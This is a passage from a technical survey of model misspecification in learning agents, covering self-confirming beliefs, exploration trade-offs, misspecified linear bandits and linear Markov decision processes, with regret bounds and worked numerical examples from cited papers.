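*Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies an agent that compares its current model with a rival and switches if the rival explains the data better by a set factor. It proves that a wrong model can survive against every possible rival, including the true one, if and only if the model has an equilibrium in which it perfectly predicts the outcomes of the agent's actions, and the agent has some chance of reaching that equilibrium and staying there. The agent's prior must also be concentrated near the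 equilibrium belief. With a more diffuse prior, some rival is certain to displace the model.

One of Ba's applications has the same asymmetry as the delivery robot example. Extremely pessimistic investors stay out of the stock market and never see the returns that would change their minds, while extremely optimistic ones trade and gradually learn the truth. A different problem arises when an agent tests its model against an unlimited number of rivals at once, because some will fit the noise and the agent may abandon even a true model.

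In *Learning and Model Validation*, Cho and Kasa (2015) study an agent that keeps testing its model and selects a new one after each failure. As the agent updates its coefficients more slowly, it comes to use one model "almost always". A long run of passed tests is therefore weak evidence about actions the agent does not usually take.

An agent could also hedge against the possibility that its list omits the true model. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) analyses an agent that hedges less when its models explain past observations well. This is sensible if the observations cover the actions that matter. With the prediction (0.6, 0), however, the agent would hedge less because of a perfect fit that carries no information about action 2.

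### The cost of exploring at random

Thompson sampling explores at random, but only in proportion to the agent's remaining uncertainty. In an example from *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024), the agent starts with too little uncertainty. Safe actions succeed half the time. There is a substantial chance that some risky action succeeds three-quarters of the time, but the agent's prior gives each risky action only a 1/T² probability of being that good, where T is the number of rounds. With ten risky actions and 1,000 rounds, the probability that the agent ever tries one is at most 1%. If a good risky action exists, the agent will almost certainly miss it and average a quarter of a success less per round than it could have.

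A fixed rate of exploration does not fade in this way. An ε-greedy agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest expected reward under its posterior. If it currently favours A, it tries action 2 in a share ε/2 of the rounds. In the self-confirming example, the log-odds of A then change by an average of

(1 − ε/2)·0.1 − (ε/2)·0.4 = 0.1 − 0.25·ε

per round, which is positive unless ε exceeds 0.4. With ε = 0.1, the agent tries action 2 once every 20 rounds, receives 0.9 on average when it does, and still grows more certain of A. The better fit of A in the other 19 rounds outweighs its poor fit in that one. A rate above 0.4 does dislodge A. But the agent must then keep taking the worse action in more than a fifth of the rounds, at a cost of over 0.06 per round, unless it later reduces the rate.

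No rate of exploration helps if one model fits the data from every action better but recommends the wrong action, as in the example with the truth at (0.8, 1.0). Exploration changes how often the agent takes each action, but A fits better for every mixture of the resulting data.

In both examples the exploring agent has the evidence it needs, since simply averaging each action's rewards would eventually show that action 2 is better. It goes wrong because it uses the rewards only to choose between two bad models. *Misspecification, equilibrium and rational choice*, a seminar abstract, states more generally that rules that learn directly from payoffs can achieve higher payoffs than Bayes' rule when the model class excludes the truth.

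Learning from averages can be slow and risky. In the self-confirming example, an agent that already knows the average reward of action 1 needs about 87 trials of action 2 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference of 0.3. With ε = 0.02, these trials take about 8,700 rounds, although an agent that schedules its probes can collect them sooner. If action 2 were worse by 0.3, the same trials would lose about 26 units of reward, and if it could wreck the robot, even one trial might be too many. The time and lost reward also grow with every action and state that needs its own trials. Avoiding these trials is a main reason for using a model that generalises from one action to another, even at the risk that the model is wrong.

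## Confidence ellipsoids in misspecified linear bandits

The linear bandit is the simplest model that generalises from one action to another. Each action, or arm, has a known vector x of d features. The model assumes that the arm's mean reward is xᵀθ*, where θ* is an unknown parameter vector shared by all arms, so trying one arm gives information about the others. With N arms and T rounds, an agent that ignores the features can keep its regret to about √(NT), while one that uses them can reach about d√T, which is lower when N is larger than d².

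The agent fits θ by regularised least squares and surrounds the estimate θ̂ with the confidence ellipsoid of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, whose shape depends on the matrix V = λI + Σxxᵀ. They set the radius to

√β = R·√(2·log(√(det V / det λI) / δ)) + √λ·S,

where R is the scale of the noise, S is an upper limit on the length of θ*, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. Because V enters only through the logarithm of its determinant, the radius grows roughly like √(d·log t) after t rounds.

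For each arm x, the ellipsoid implies a range of possible mean rewards, centred on xᵀθ̂ with half-width √β·√(xᵀV⁻¹x). The optimistic algorithm LinUCB, which some papers call OFUL, chooses the arm whose range has the highest upper bound.

### The error that the radius leaves out

Suppose now that the rewards are only roughly linear. Let θ* be the parameter whose largest error over all the arms is as small as possible, and let ε be that largest error. The reward in each round is then xᵀθ* + Δ + η, where η is noise and Δ, which lies between −ε and ε, is the arm's departure from the linear model. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, write the estimation error as

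θ̂ − θ* = V⁻¹·Σxη − λ·V⁻¹·θ* + V⁻¹·ΣxΔ.

The radius √β covers the noise term and the λ term but not the Δ term. The noise sum Σxη grows only like √t, but ΣxΔ can grow in proportion to t because the departures Δ need not cancel out, particularly if the agent keeps taking the same arms.

To be sure of covering θ*, the agent would have to enlarge the radius by the size of the Δ term. In the units of the radius, this is at most √(ΣΔ²), which is at most ε√t. Liu and colleagues use a looser bound with an extra factor of √d. The addition can therefore grow like √t, far faster than the standard radius. With ten features, feature vectors of unit length, unit noise, λ = S = 1, δ = 5% and ε = 0.05, the worst-case addition exceeds the standard radius after about 44,000 rounds.

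Covering θ* is also a weaker guarantee than covering the true reward function, since no θ predicts every arm correctly. Even an agent that knew θ* exactly could choose an arm 2ε worse than the best, if the predictions from θ* are ε too low for the best arm and ε too high for the chosen one.

### An agent that gives up the better arm

Suppose there are two arms and one feature, which equals 1 for arm 1 and 2 for arm 2. The model predicts mean rewards of θ and 2θ, so arm 2 looks better if θ is positive and arm 1 looks better if θ is negative. The true means are −1 and −0.5, so arm 2 is better.

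Data from arm 1 alone would give θ = −1, and data from arm 2 alone would give θ = −0.25. After n₁ trials of arm 1 and n₂ of arm 2, least squares gives, apart from noise and the small effect of λ,

θ̂ = (n₁·(−1) + 4n₂·(−0.25)) / (n₁ + 4n₂).

This is a weighted average of −1 and −0.25, so it is negative whichever arms the agent has tried. The parameter with the smallest worst-case error is θ* = −0.5, with ε = 0.5. It predicts −0.5 for arm 1 and −1 for arm 2, which reverses their true order.

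LinUCB starts well on this problem because it chooses arm 2 as long as the upper end of its interval for θ is positive, and the interval is wide at first. The estimate soon approaches −0.25 as the interval narrows. With unit noise, λ = S = 1 and δ = 5%, the upper end falls below zero after about 80 rounds, ignoring chance variation. The agent then switches to arm 1, which moves the estimate towards −1, so it has no reason to return to arm 2.

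After 10,000 rounds, the interval runs from about −1.03 to −0.93. The agent's estimated reward for arm 2 is now about −1.95, although that arm averaged about −0.5 in the opening rounds. The agent has lost 0.5 in every round since the switch, nearly 5,000 in total. As in the earlier bandit examples, averaging each arm's rewards separately would have shown which arm was better.

*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) uses the same two features in a counterexample to LinUCB, but gives arm 1 a negative mean and arm 2 a positive one. The sign of the estimate then depends on which arm the agent has tried more. The proof supposes that the agent begins with a long run of arm 1 and then stays with it. An agent that began with arm 2 would tend to stay with arm 2. When both means are negative, the order of the trials makes no difference.

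### One exceptional arm

This weakness extends beyond ellipsoids. Ghosh and colleagues proved the first general negative result for misspecified linear bandits. Any algorithm with regret of order d√T on every truly linear problem must have regret proportional to T on some problem where just one arm departs from the linear model.

Their argument starts from a linear problem with about √T arms, one of which is better than all the others by nearly 1. An agent with regret of order √T can play the inferior arms for at most a constant multiple of √T rounds in total. Since there are about √T inferior arms, it plays at least one of them no more than a constant number of times on average, however large T is. For instance, if the agent plays 1,000 inferior arms for a total of 5,000 rounds out of a million, it plays at least one of them five times or fewer.

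If that arm instead had the highest mean reward and everything else stayed the same, the agent could detect the difference only by trying the arm, and it might well not try it often enough. With a probability that does not fall as T grows, it would behave as it did in the linear problem and choose that problem's best arm in nearly every round.

An agent that ignored the features would have regret of about T^(3/4) on a problem with √T arms, so its average regret per round would still go to zero. The linear agent is more efficient on linear problems because it skips trials that seem unnecessary, but here those trials would have revealed the exceptional arm. The theorem requires a large departure from linearity, since the exceptional arm has to rise from far below the best arm to above it. Ghosh and colleagues cite an earlier result that LinUCB keeps its usual regret when departures are small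 enough.

### Testing the model before using it

Ghosh and colleagues propose that the agent test for linearity first. It tries d + 1 arms k times each and fits θ to the first d. It then compares the range the ellipsoid implies for the last arm with a confidence interval from that arm's own rewards. If the two overlap, the agent runs LinUCB for the remaining rounds. Otherwise, it discards the features and runs ordinary UCB, which keeps a separate interval for each arm.

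Such a test easily detects the misspecification in the two-arm example. The rewards of arm 1 imply a mean of −2 for arm 2, whose true mean is −0.5, and fewer than 20 trials of each arm give a standard test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In general, though, the test works only if departures from linearity are so widespread that a fit to almost any d arms mispredicts almost any other arm. It usually misses a single exceptional arm, which has only a 10% chance of being included if the agent tests 51 arms out of 500.

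Ghosh and colleagues tried the method on search-ranking data from Yahoo, grouped into 500 arms with 50 features. A linear fit missed the arms' mean ratings by 0.15 on average, against an average rating of 1.13. With 70 trials per tested arm, the agent correctly rejected linearity and avoided LinUCB's high regret, but the test alone took 3,570 rounds. With 10 trials per arm, the intervals were so wide that they overlapped, and the agent ran LinUCB.

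### Widening the ellipsoid by a known error

An agent that knows ε can add the missing ε√t to the radius. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) gives a refined version of this correction, in which the added term depends on the data.

In the two-arm example, V grows by 4 each time the agent takes arm 2, so adding ε√t to the radius adds about ε/2 to the half-width of the interval for θ. With ε = 0.5, the added 0.25 is just enough to keep the upper end above zero, so the agent stays with arm 2. If the agent assumes ε = 0.4, the upper end still falls below zero, but after about 2,400 rounds instead of 80.

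Assuming too large an error also hurts performance. Suppose the true means were −0.5 and −1, which fit the model exactly, and the agent assumed ε = 0.6. Its interval would stay so wide that it would keep choosing arm 2, now the worse arm, in about 15% of rounds.

With the correct ε, the total regret is of order d√T + ε√d·T. The first term is the usual regret from learning, and its average per round goes to zero. The second term adds a loss of about ε√d per round that does not shrink over time. With 100 features and ε = 0.01, this loss is 0.1 per round, and ignoring constants, the second term exceeds the first after a million rounds.

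### Why the loss grows with the number of features

A linear model can be nearly right about every arm the agent has tried and much further off about an arm it hasn't. Suppose there are 100 features, and each of 100 arms has one feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. One more arm, which the agent hasn't tried, has every feature equal to 0.1, so the model predicts its reward as a tenth of the sum of the other rewards. If the first 100 arms each have a mean reward of ε, the prediction for the last arm is 10ε, or ε√d. Its true mean could be −ε even if some linear model is within ε of the truth for every arm, because θ = 0 would be such a model.

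Lattimore and colleagues show that this is close to the worst that can happen if the agent chooses its test arms well. They use optimal experimental design, which distributes the trials so that the least certain prediction is as accurate as possible. Apart from noise, the error of any prediction is then at most ε(1 + √(2d)). The agent needs to test at most about 4d·log log d + 16 arms, however many there are in total. For 100 features, that is around 630 arms.

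The agent may have to try an enormous number of arms to do much better than ε√d. A high-dimensional space can contain exponentially many feature vectors that are nearly orthogonal. Suppose each belongs to an arm, and one arm has reward 1 while the others have reward 0. If θ equals the feature vector of the arm with reward 1, the model predicts 1 for that arm and nearly 0 for the rest. The rewards are therefore almost linear whichever arm has reward 1, and the agent has to search for it, trying half the arms on average. With ε = 0.1 and 10,000 features, there can be about 268,000 such arms.

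Ordinary prediction problems do not have this extra factor. A forecaster scored on its average error, on cases like those in its data, loses little when a few predictions are far off. A bandit agent looks for the arm with the highest predicted reward, which may be one whose prediction is badly wrong. In problems with several steps, the errors also compound.

### Eliminating arms in phases

The main algorithm of Lattimore and colleagues, phased elimination, shrinks a set of arms instead of a set of parameters. In each phase, the agent distributes its trials over the remaining arms according to a near-optimal design and fits θ afresh. It then removes every arm whose predicted reward is below the highest by more than a margin that allows for noise. Each phase is about twice as long as the previous one and uses a narrower margin.

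The agent can run this algorithm without knowing ε. Misspecification may make the agent remove the best arm, but it then keeps another that is worse by at most a multiple of ε√d. This can happen in every phase, and the number of phases grows like log T, so the lasting part of the regret becomes ε√d·T·log T. An agent that knows ε can widen the margin enough to keep the best arm, which removes the logarithm. Lattimore and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches their result up to logarithmic factors when there are about as many arms as rounds, so no algorithm can avoid lasting regret on every problem of this kind.

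### When the size of the error is unknown

Phased elimination relies on a fixed set of arms. In a contextual bandit, the available arms or their features change from round to round, as when a website recommends articles to visitors of different ages and interests. LinUCB can handle these changes, but its correction requires knowing ε. The agent cannot simply estimate ε from its data, because the largest error may be on an arm it has never tried.

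*Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to estimate ε by running several copies of an algorithm, each tuned to a different value. These values fall by a factor of about 2.7 from one copy to the next, so 13 copies are enough for a million rounds. Unless the true error is negligible, one copy has nearly the right value. A master algorithm treats the copies as the arms of another bandit and learns which to follow.

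The copies choose arms at random instead of using ellipsoids, with lower probabilities for arms that look worse. In the version for K separate arms, an arm whose predicted reward is g below the highest gets probability 1/(K + γg), where a larger γ means less exploration. A copy tuned to ε keeps γ below about √K/ε. With ten arms and ε = 0.1, an arm that looks 0.3 worse than the best has a probability of at least 5%. With ε = 0.01, the minimum is about 1%.

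A copy that the master algorithm rarely follows gets little data and learns slowly, so the right copy could look poor just because it was rarely followed. Foster and colleagues use a master whose regret bound improves as a copy's probability falls, by enough to offset the slower learning. The expected regret is then of order d√T·log T + ε√d·T, and the algorithm doesn't need to know ε in advance.

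In this bound, ε is the root mean square over rounds of the largest error among the arms available in each round. If the model is wrong by 0.5 in 1% of rounds and exact in the rest, ε is 0.05, a tenth of the worst-case error.

*Contexts can be Cheap* (Hanna, Yang and Fragouli, 2022) gives a similar bound that holds with high probability, not just on average. It assumes that the contexts are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, which allows the problem to be converted into a series of problems with fixed arms. When ε is unknown, the lasting term in the bound has an extra factor of log T. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) does not use the master algorithm. Its agent reverts to a safe policy when there is evidence that misspecification is increasing its regret.

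The agent does not need to know ε to use these methods, but they do not remove the lasting loss. The agent also cannot work out the size of that loss from the guarantees, because they depend on the unknown ε.

### When average regret still goes to zero

The lasting loss of ε√d per round is a worst case, and several conditions rule it out. The simplest is a clear gap in mean reward between the best arm and the others. In *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) give an algorithm that has the same regret bound as in the linear case, up to logarithmic factors, if ε is below about the smallest such gap divided by √d. Above that threshold, efficient learning is impossible in general. With a gap of 0.5 and 100 features, the threshold is about 0.05, again ignoring logarithms. The algorithm fits θ only to rounds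 whose feature vectors are still highly uncertain, which limits how many departures from linearity can accumulate in the estimate.

A model may also be accurate about good arms and poor about bad ones. Liu and colleagues require that the error for each arm be at most a fraction ρ of the arm's shortfall:

|xᵀθ* − μ(x)| ≤ ρ·(μ* − μ(x)),

where μ(x) is the arm's true mean reward and μ* is the highest mean reward. Here θ* is a parameter that satisfies this condition, which requires it to predict the best arm exactly.

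Under this condition, the Δ term in the estimation error no longer grows like √t. Each Δ is at most ρ times the regret in that round, so the term stays small as long as the agent mostly takes good arms. Liu and colleagues use this in an induction, where coverage up to the present round limits the regret so far, which limits the Δ term and preserves coverage in the next round. If ρ is small enough, doubling β is sufficient, and LinUCB's total regret grows only like √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

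However, the permitted errors are very small. For LinUCB with ten features, a million rounds, and the noise scale and limits on feature and parameter length all equal to 1, the proof requires ρ below about 0.004. An arm whose mean reward is 1 below the best can then deviate from its linear prediction by at most about 0.004. A version of phased elimination allows ρ up to 1/(16√d), or about 0.02 for ten features, regardless of the number of rounds. Liu and colleagues also relax the condition to allow an error that shifts every arm's prediction by the same amount, in which case the agent fits an additional constant.

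Large errors can be harmless too if the estimates still rank the best arm first. In the two-arm example, suppose we add 3 to both rewards, so that the true means are 2 and 2.5. The smallest possible worst-case error and the gap between the arms are both still 0.5. But fitting data from arm 1 alone now gives θ = 2, and fitting data from arm 2 alone gives θ = 1.25. Every fit is between these values and ranks arm 2 first, so the agent settles on the better arm.

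*Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) turns this observation into a general condition. It calls a problem robust if least squares ranks the best arm first no matter how the agent has distributed its trials. Only the fits that pass exactly through d arms need to be checked, because every other fit is a weighted average of these. In one example, two arms have features 3 and 1 and mean rewards 20 and 18. The model's error is 8.5, more than four times the reward gap of 2, yet every fit ranks the first arm higher.

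Banerjee and Gopalan prove that unmodified LinUCB has regret of order √T on such problems, provided slightly different mean rewards would also satisfy the condition. The same holds for an ε-greedy agent that explores with probability 1/√t in round t. Their result explains how a badly wrong model can still lead to good decisions, but an agent cannot use it as a safeguard without knowing a good deal about the true rewards. In the two-arm example, it would need to know whether the mean rewards were positive or negative.

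### Finding every good arm

In some tasks, the reward during learning matters less than the accuracy of the final selection. A drug company, for example, may want to find all compounds nearly as good as the best, because some will fail in later testing. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents LinFACT, an algorithm for finding every arm within a chosen tolerance ε of the best (ε here is not the size of the misspecification). LinFACT works in phases, and its most efficient version chooses trials that sharpen comparisons between pairs of arms instead of estimates of individual arms. In experiments on synthetic data and a drug-discovery dataset, it needed fewer trials than existing methods.

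The paper also bounds the expected number of trials when the model is misspecified, and analyses how knowing the size of the misspecification in advance changes the bound. With 100 features and a misspecification of 0.01, a prediction can be wrong by about 0.1 even after many trials, because more trials can reduce the noise but do not correct the model. If an arm's predicted reward is within that margin of the cut-off, the agent has to try that arm directly, often enough to decide whether it belongs on the list.

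## Misspecification in linear Markov decision processes

In a linear bandit, an action affects only the present reward. In a Markov decision process it also affects which states come next, so the agent must predict later rewards too, and it bases those predictions partly on its own estimates. A linear Markov decision process extends the linear model to this case. Each state-action pair has a known vector φ(s, a) of d features, an episode lasts H steps, and at step h

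r_h(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀθ_h and P_h(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀμ_h(s′).

The agent doesn't know θ_h or the vectors μ_h(s′), one for each possible next state s′. These parameters may differ between the steps of an episode but must be the same in every episode.

The model is easiest to picture when the features are non-negative and add up to 1. Each state-action pair then mixes d basic transition patterns in the proportions given by its features. Suppose a delivery robot knows these proportions but has to learn the patterns. If it reaches its depot with probability 0.9 under the first pattern and 0.5 under the second, an action with features (0.75, 0.25) gets it there with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8.

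The action value Q_h(s, a) is the expected total reward from step h onwards if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. In a linear process, Q_h is linear in the features for every policy, because the expected value of the next state is a mixture, in the same proportions, of its expected values under the d patterns.

### Least-squares value iteration with optimism

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, used this property to build LSVI-UCB, the first algorithm for linear processes with guarantees on both running time and data, without a simulator or further assumptions. Before each episode, the agent works backwards from step H to step 1. At each step h it does the following:

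1. It takes the action a, reward r and next state s′ that it recorded at step h of each past episode, and computes the target y = r + max over a′ of Q_{h+1}(s′, a′). After the last step, Q is zero.
2. It fits a weight vector w by regularised least squares, to predict these targets from the features.
3. It sets Q_h(s, a) = min{ φᵀw + β·√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), H }, where Λ = λI + Σφφᵀ, summed over the past episodes.

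The agent then runs the episode, always taking the action with the highest Q_h. The term with β is an optimism bonus, the same half-width that LinUCB takes from its confidence ellipsoid. Since Q_{h+1} includes its own bonus, uncertainty about a distant state also raises the estimates for actions that lead there, which draws the agent towards it.

If the process is exactly linear and each reward is between 0 and 1, the regret after T steps is of order √(d³H³T), ignoring logarithms. With H = 1, this is √d times the usual bandit bound. The extra factor arises because the targets depend on value estimates from the same data. The noise bound must therefore hold for every value function the algorithm might produce, and the bonus alone adds a d × d matrix of parameters to these functions. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) reduced the regret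 to d√(H³K) for K episodes, which is optimal up to logarithms.

### How errors pass from one step to the next

Suppose the robot once received a reward of 0.3 at step 9 and arrived in a state where its highest estimate for step 10 is 0.6. The target for step 9 is then 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. If the best action in that state is worth only 0.5, the target is 0.1 too high. Every past episode that reached the same state has the same error in its target, so averaging over more episodes doesn't remove it. The fit at step 9 adds its own error, and both errors enter the targets for step 8.

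Jin and colleagues measure misspecification by ζ. They require that some linear model predict every reward to within ζ and every next-state distribution to within ζ in total variation distance, which is the amount of probability the model assigns to the wrong next states. Misplaced probability can change later reward by up to H, so the targets can depart from linearity by about ζH.

As in a bandit, such departures need not cancel out, so the agent has to widen its bonus. In episode k it uses

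β = c·H·(d√ι + ζ√(dk)),

where c is a constant and ι is a logarithmic factor. The second term is the addition for misspecification. Even with this addition, the estimates may fall short of the true optimal values, by up to 4ζH for each remaining step. With ten steps and ζ = 0.001, the shortfall at the start of an episode is at most 0.4, out of a possible total reward of 10.

The regret is then of order

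√(d³H³T) + ζ·d·H·T,

again ignoring logarithms. In the second term, ζH is the possible error in a single target. One factor of √d comes from the way least squares accumulates these errors, and another from the bonus, whose multiplier √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) averages about √(d/k) over the actions the agent takes. The product ζH√(dk) × √(d/k) is ζdH, which no longer depends on k, so the agent can lose this much at every one of the T steps.

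With ten features, ten steps and ζ = 0.001, the lasting loss is about 0.1 per step, or 1 per episode, if we ignore constants. Its total exceeds the ordinary loss from learning after about ten million episodes. With ζ = 0.01, the lasting loss would be 1 per step, which is the largest possible reward, so the guarantee is vacuous.

Actual performance can be much better than the bound guarantees. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation Under Adaptivity Constraints* (2021) tested two variants of LSVI-UCB that update their policies only rarely. In the test problem, each action had some probability, up to ζ, of sending the agent to a state that the linear model did not predict. Both variants performed reasonably well for ζ between 0.05 and 0.4. However, these departures from the model were random, while the bound also covers departures placed where they do the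 most harm.

### Inherent Bellman error

In a linear Markov decision process, an error of 0.1 in the value of every next state shifts the fitted values one step earlier by 0.1, because the transition probabilities sum to 1. Errors from different steps therefore add. Without the linear structure, they can multiply, even if the features represent the true values perfectly.

Suppose there is one state and two actions, with a single feature that equals 1 for action 1 and 2 for action 2, and all rewards average zero. The weight w = 0 is then exactly right at every step. Suppose also that the agent's data all come from action 1, and noise makes the estimate of w 0.01 at step 10. The highest estimated value at step 10 is then 0.02, for action 2. Ignoring bonuses, this is the average target for action 1 at step 9, so the fit gives w = 0.02 there. The estimate doubles at each earlier step and reaches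 5.12 at step 1. The process is not linear in this feature, because linearity would require the next state to be twice as likely after action 2 as after action 1, and both probabilities are 1.

Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, use a measure that detects this problem. The inherent Bellman error is the largest value, over all steps, of

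max over w′ of min over w of max over (s, a) of | φ(s, a)ᵀw − r(s, a) − E[ max over a′ of φ(s′, a′)ᵀw′ ] |.

The inherent Bellman error measures how closely a linear function can fit the exact average targets computed from any linear value function for the next step, with weights w′. Suppose values in the two-action example must lie between −1 and 1. If w′ = 0.5, the next state appears to be worth 1, so both actions should have value 1. A linear model gives action 1 half the value of action 2, so it can give action 1 at most 0.5. The inherent Bellman error is therefore 0.5, even though the features represent the true values exactly.

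Every linear process has an inherent Bellman error of zero, but so do some processes that are not linear. In one of Zanette and colleagues' examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor and earns a reward only by walking straight to one end. Two features, one for walking right at every step and one for walking left, are enough for zero error at any corridor length. Representing the corridor as a linear process would require more features as its length increased.

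The weaker assumption rules out LSVI-UCB's bonus. Adding the bonus and capping values at H makes the value function nonlinear, and a low inherent Bellman error guarantees nothing about targets computed from nonlinear functions. Zanette and colleagues' algorithm, ELEANOR, instead searches over the weights themselves. At each step it may move the weights away from the least-squares fit, within an ellipsoid of radius

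√α = √β + √λ·R + √k·I.

Here √β accounts for noise, R limits the length of the weight vector, I is the inherent Bellman error and k is the current episode number. ELEANOR chooses the weights for all H steps together to maximize the predicted value of the starting state.

The term √k·I widens the ellipsoids enough to contain the weights that best fit the exact targets, computed backwards from the last step, so the predicted value of the starting state is at most H·I below the true optimum. With values scaled to be at most 1, the regret after K episodes is of order H·d·√K + H·√d·I·K. In general, no algorithm can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

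For ten features, ten steps and I = 0.001, ELEANOR's bound gives a lasting loss of about 3% of the maximum reward in each episode. LSVI-UCB's bound gives about 10% for ζ = 0.001, a value that corresponds to a similar inherent Bellman error on this scale. But ELEANOR requires I as an input, and no efficient method is known for its search except when H = 1, where it becomes LinUCB with a wider ellipsoid.

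### When a small error requires exponentially many trials

An apparently milder assumption is that some linear function predicts the action values of every policy to within δ. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that this is not enough. On some problems of this kind, with total reward at most 1, any algorithm that finds a policy within 0.5 of the best with probability 0.9 needs a number of episodes of order

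min{ S, 2^H, exp(dδ²/16) },

where S is the number of states. Once δ exceeds a constant multiple of √(H/d), this number can be exponential in H.

The hard problem is a binary tree in which the agent goes left or right at each step. Exactly one state at the bottom has a reward of 1, and all other states have 0. With 20 levels there are 524,288 states at the bottom, and the agent must try about half of them on average to find the reward. The feature vectors at each level are nearly orthogonal, as in the bandit problem with a single rewarding arm, so the values are almost linear in the features wherever the reward is, and the features don't help the agent find it. About 10,500 features are enough to keep the approximation error within δ = 0.1.

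This problem is hard even though the agent knows every transition in advance. The difficulty doesn't depend on an unlucky choice of features, since random vectors work for almost any such tree. The same paper gives an exponential lower bound for problems where a linear rule represents the optimal policy exactly, with a clear margin between the actions. By contrast, an earlier result shows that the agent can learn with polynomially many samples if transitions and rewards are deterministic and the optimal action values are exactly linear.

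Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz replied that efficient learning is still possible if the agent accepts a loss of about δ√d. Their reinforcement-learning result assumes a simulator in which the agent can try any action in any state. This result is consistent with the lower bound, because in the tree with 10,500 features and δ = 0.1 the permitted loss is about 10, ten times the largest possible reward. With 1,000 features and δ = 0.001, the permitted loss would be about 0.03, ignoring constants and the dependence on H, and the exponential lower bound would be trivial.

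A stronger assumption about the transitions also avoids the need for exponentially many samples. Du and colleagues prove the same lower bound when a linear model predicts each transition probability to within δ, but these small errors can add up. If 1,000 next states each have a probability that is wrong by 0.001, the model may have put half of the total probability in the wrong places. Jin and colleagues' total variation condition limits the sum of these errors, which is why LSVI-UCB can learn efficiently.

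### Sparse features

The factor of √d can also disappear if only a few features matter. Du, Yang and Wang (2024), in *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation*, assume that at each step some linear function of only k features predicts the optimal action values to within ε. The agent doesn't know which features these are. Their algorithm finds a policy whose loss is at most 2Hε, plus terms that more data and a finer search can make as small as desired. With 1,000 features, ten steps, ε = 0.001 and a maximum total reward of 1, the 2Hε term is 0.02. OLIVE, an existing elimination method, would guarantee only that the loss is at most about H√d·ε, or 0.3.

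Solving the last step as a sparse bandit and working backwards can double the errors at every step. Du, Yang and Wang prove that, even with one feature, a bandit algorithm that estimates every arm to better than 2ε must use at least 0.9 samples per arm. Their algorithm avoids the doubling by keeping a separate list of candidate weights for each step. It repeatedly picks the candidates that predict the highest values, runs the resulting policy, and deletes candidates whose predictions differ too much from the observed reward plus the next step's predicted value.

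The number of samples grows like d^k. With d = 1,000 features, that factor is 10⁶ for k = 2 and 10¹⁵ for k = 5, so the method is practical only for very small k.

The loss must grow roughly in proportion to H, even if there is only one feature. To prove this, Du, Yang and Wang divide the steps into blocks and put a reward of ε at the end of a binary tree in each block. With 100 steps in blocks of 20, there are five rewards, each at one of about a million state-action pairs. The rewards are too small for the given approximation to reveal where they are, so the agent has to search each tree or give up its reward.

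### Misspecification as corruption

In bandits, average regret can still go to zero if each arm's error is at most a fraction ρ of its shortfall from the best arm. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, extended this to decision processes by treating misspecification as corruption. The agent acts as if the process were exactly linear and an adversary had altered some of its observations. A suitable corruption-robust algorithm has regret of at most

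C₁·√T + C₂·C,

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the problem and C is the total alteration over the actions that the agent actually takes.

If each action's error is at most ρ times its shortfall, C is at most ρ times the regret R, so roughly R ≤ C₁√T + C₂·ρ·R. If C₂·ρ is at most ¼, this gives R ≤ (4/3)·C₁√T, and average regret goes to zero as T grows. The full proof is more complicated because a corruption-robust algorithm needs an upper bound on C in advance, and C depends on the regret. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues obtain a bound of 6C₁√T plus another term of order √T. The agent needs C₁ and C₂ as inputs, but not ρ.

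For decision processes, the condition applies to whole policies and requires the expected total transition error along a policy's path to be at most ρ times the gap between the policy's value and the optimal value. If ρ is below about 1/(dH), the regret is of order √(d³H²T), ignoring logarithmic factors. This was the first result of its kind for reinforcement learning.

The condition allows large errors in states that every policy rarely reaches, but little error along typical paths. With ten features and ten steps, ρ can be at most about 0.01, so a policy whose expected reward is 1 below the best can encounter a total error of at most 0.01, and an optimal policy can encounter none. The reduction requires more accuracy than necessary, at least in bandits, where it needs ρ below about 1/d, while a specialised algorithm in the same paper only needs ρ below about 1/√d. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues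 show that no algorithm can tolerate a ρ much larger than about 1/√d.

### Learning without exploration

LSVI-UCB and ELEANOR explore through optimism, but in some problems the agent doesn't need to explore, because its actions don't affect what it can learn. In *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) study problems where all the randomness is exogenous, meaning it evolves independently of the agent's actions. The agent also knows exactly how its actions and the random events together determine rewards and next states.

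For example, if a shop has 5 units in stock, orders 3 and then receives demand for 6, it ends with 2. It can work out that it would have ended with 9 if it had ordered 10. The shop can use each day's demand to work out how every possible order would have turned out, so it can correct a wrong belief about an order size it never tries.

Liang and colleagues' algorithm, LSVI-PE, estimates the probabilities of the random events from counts. It then works backwards as LSVI-UCB does, but without a bonus, and fits its values at a fixed set of N "anchor" states chosen by the designer. The agent always takes the action that looks best. The regret after K episodes is of order

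(H + √(N/λ₀))·M·H·√K + (H/√λ₀)·ε·K,

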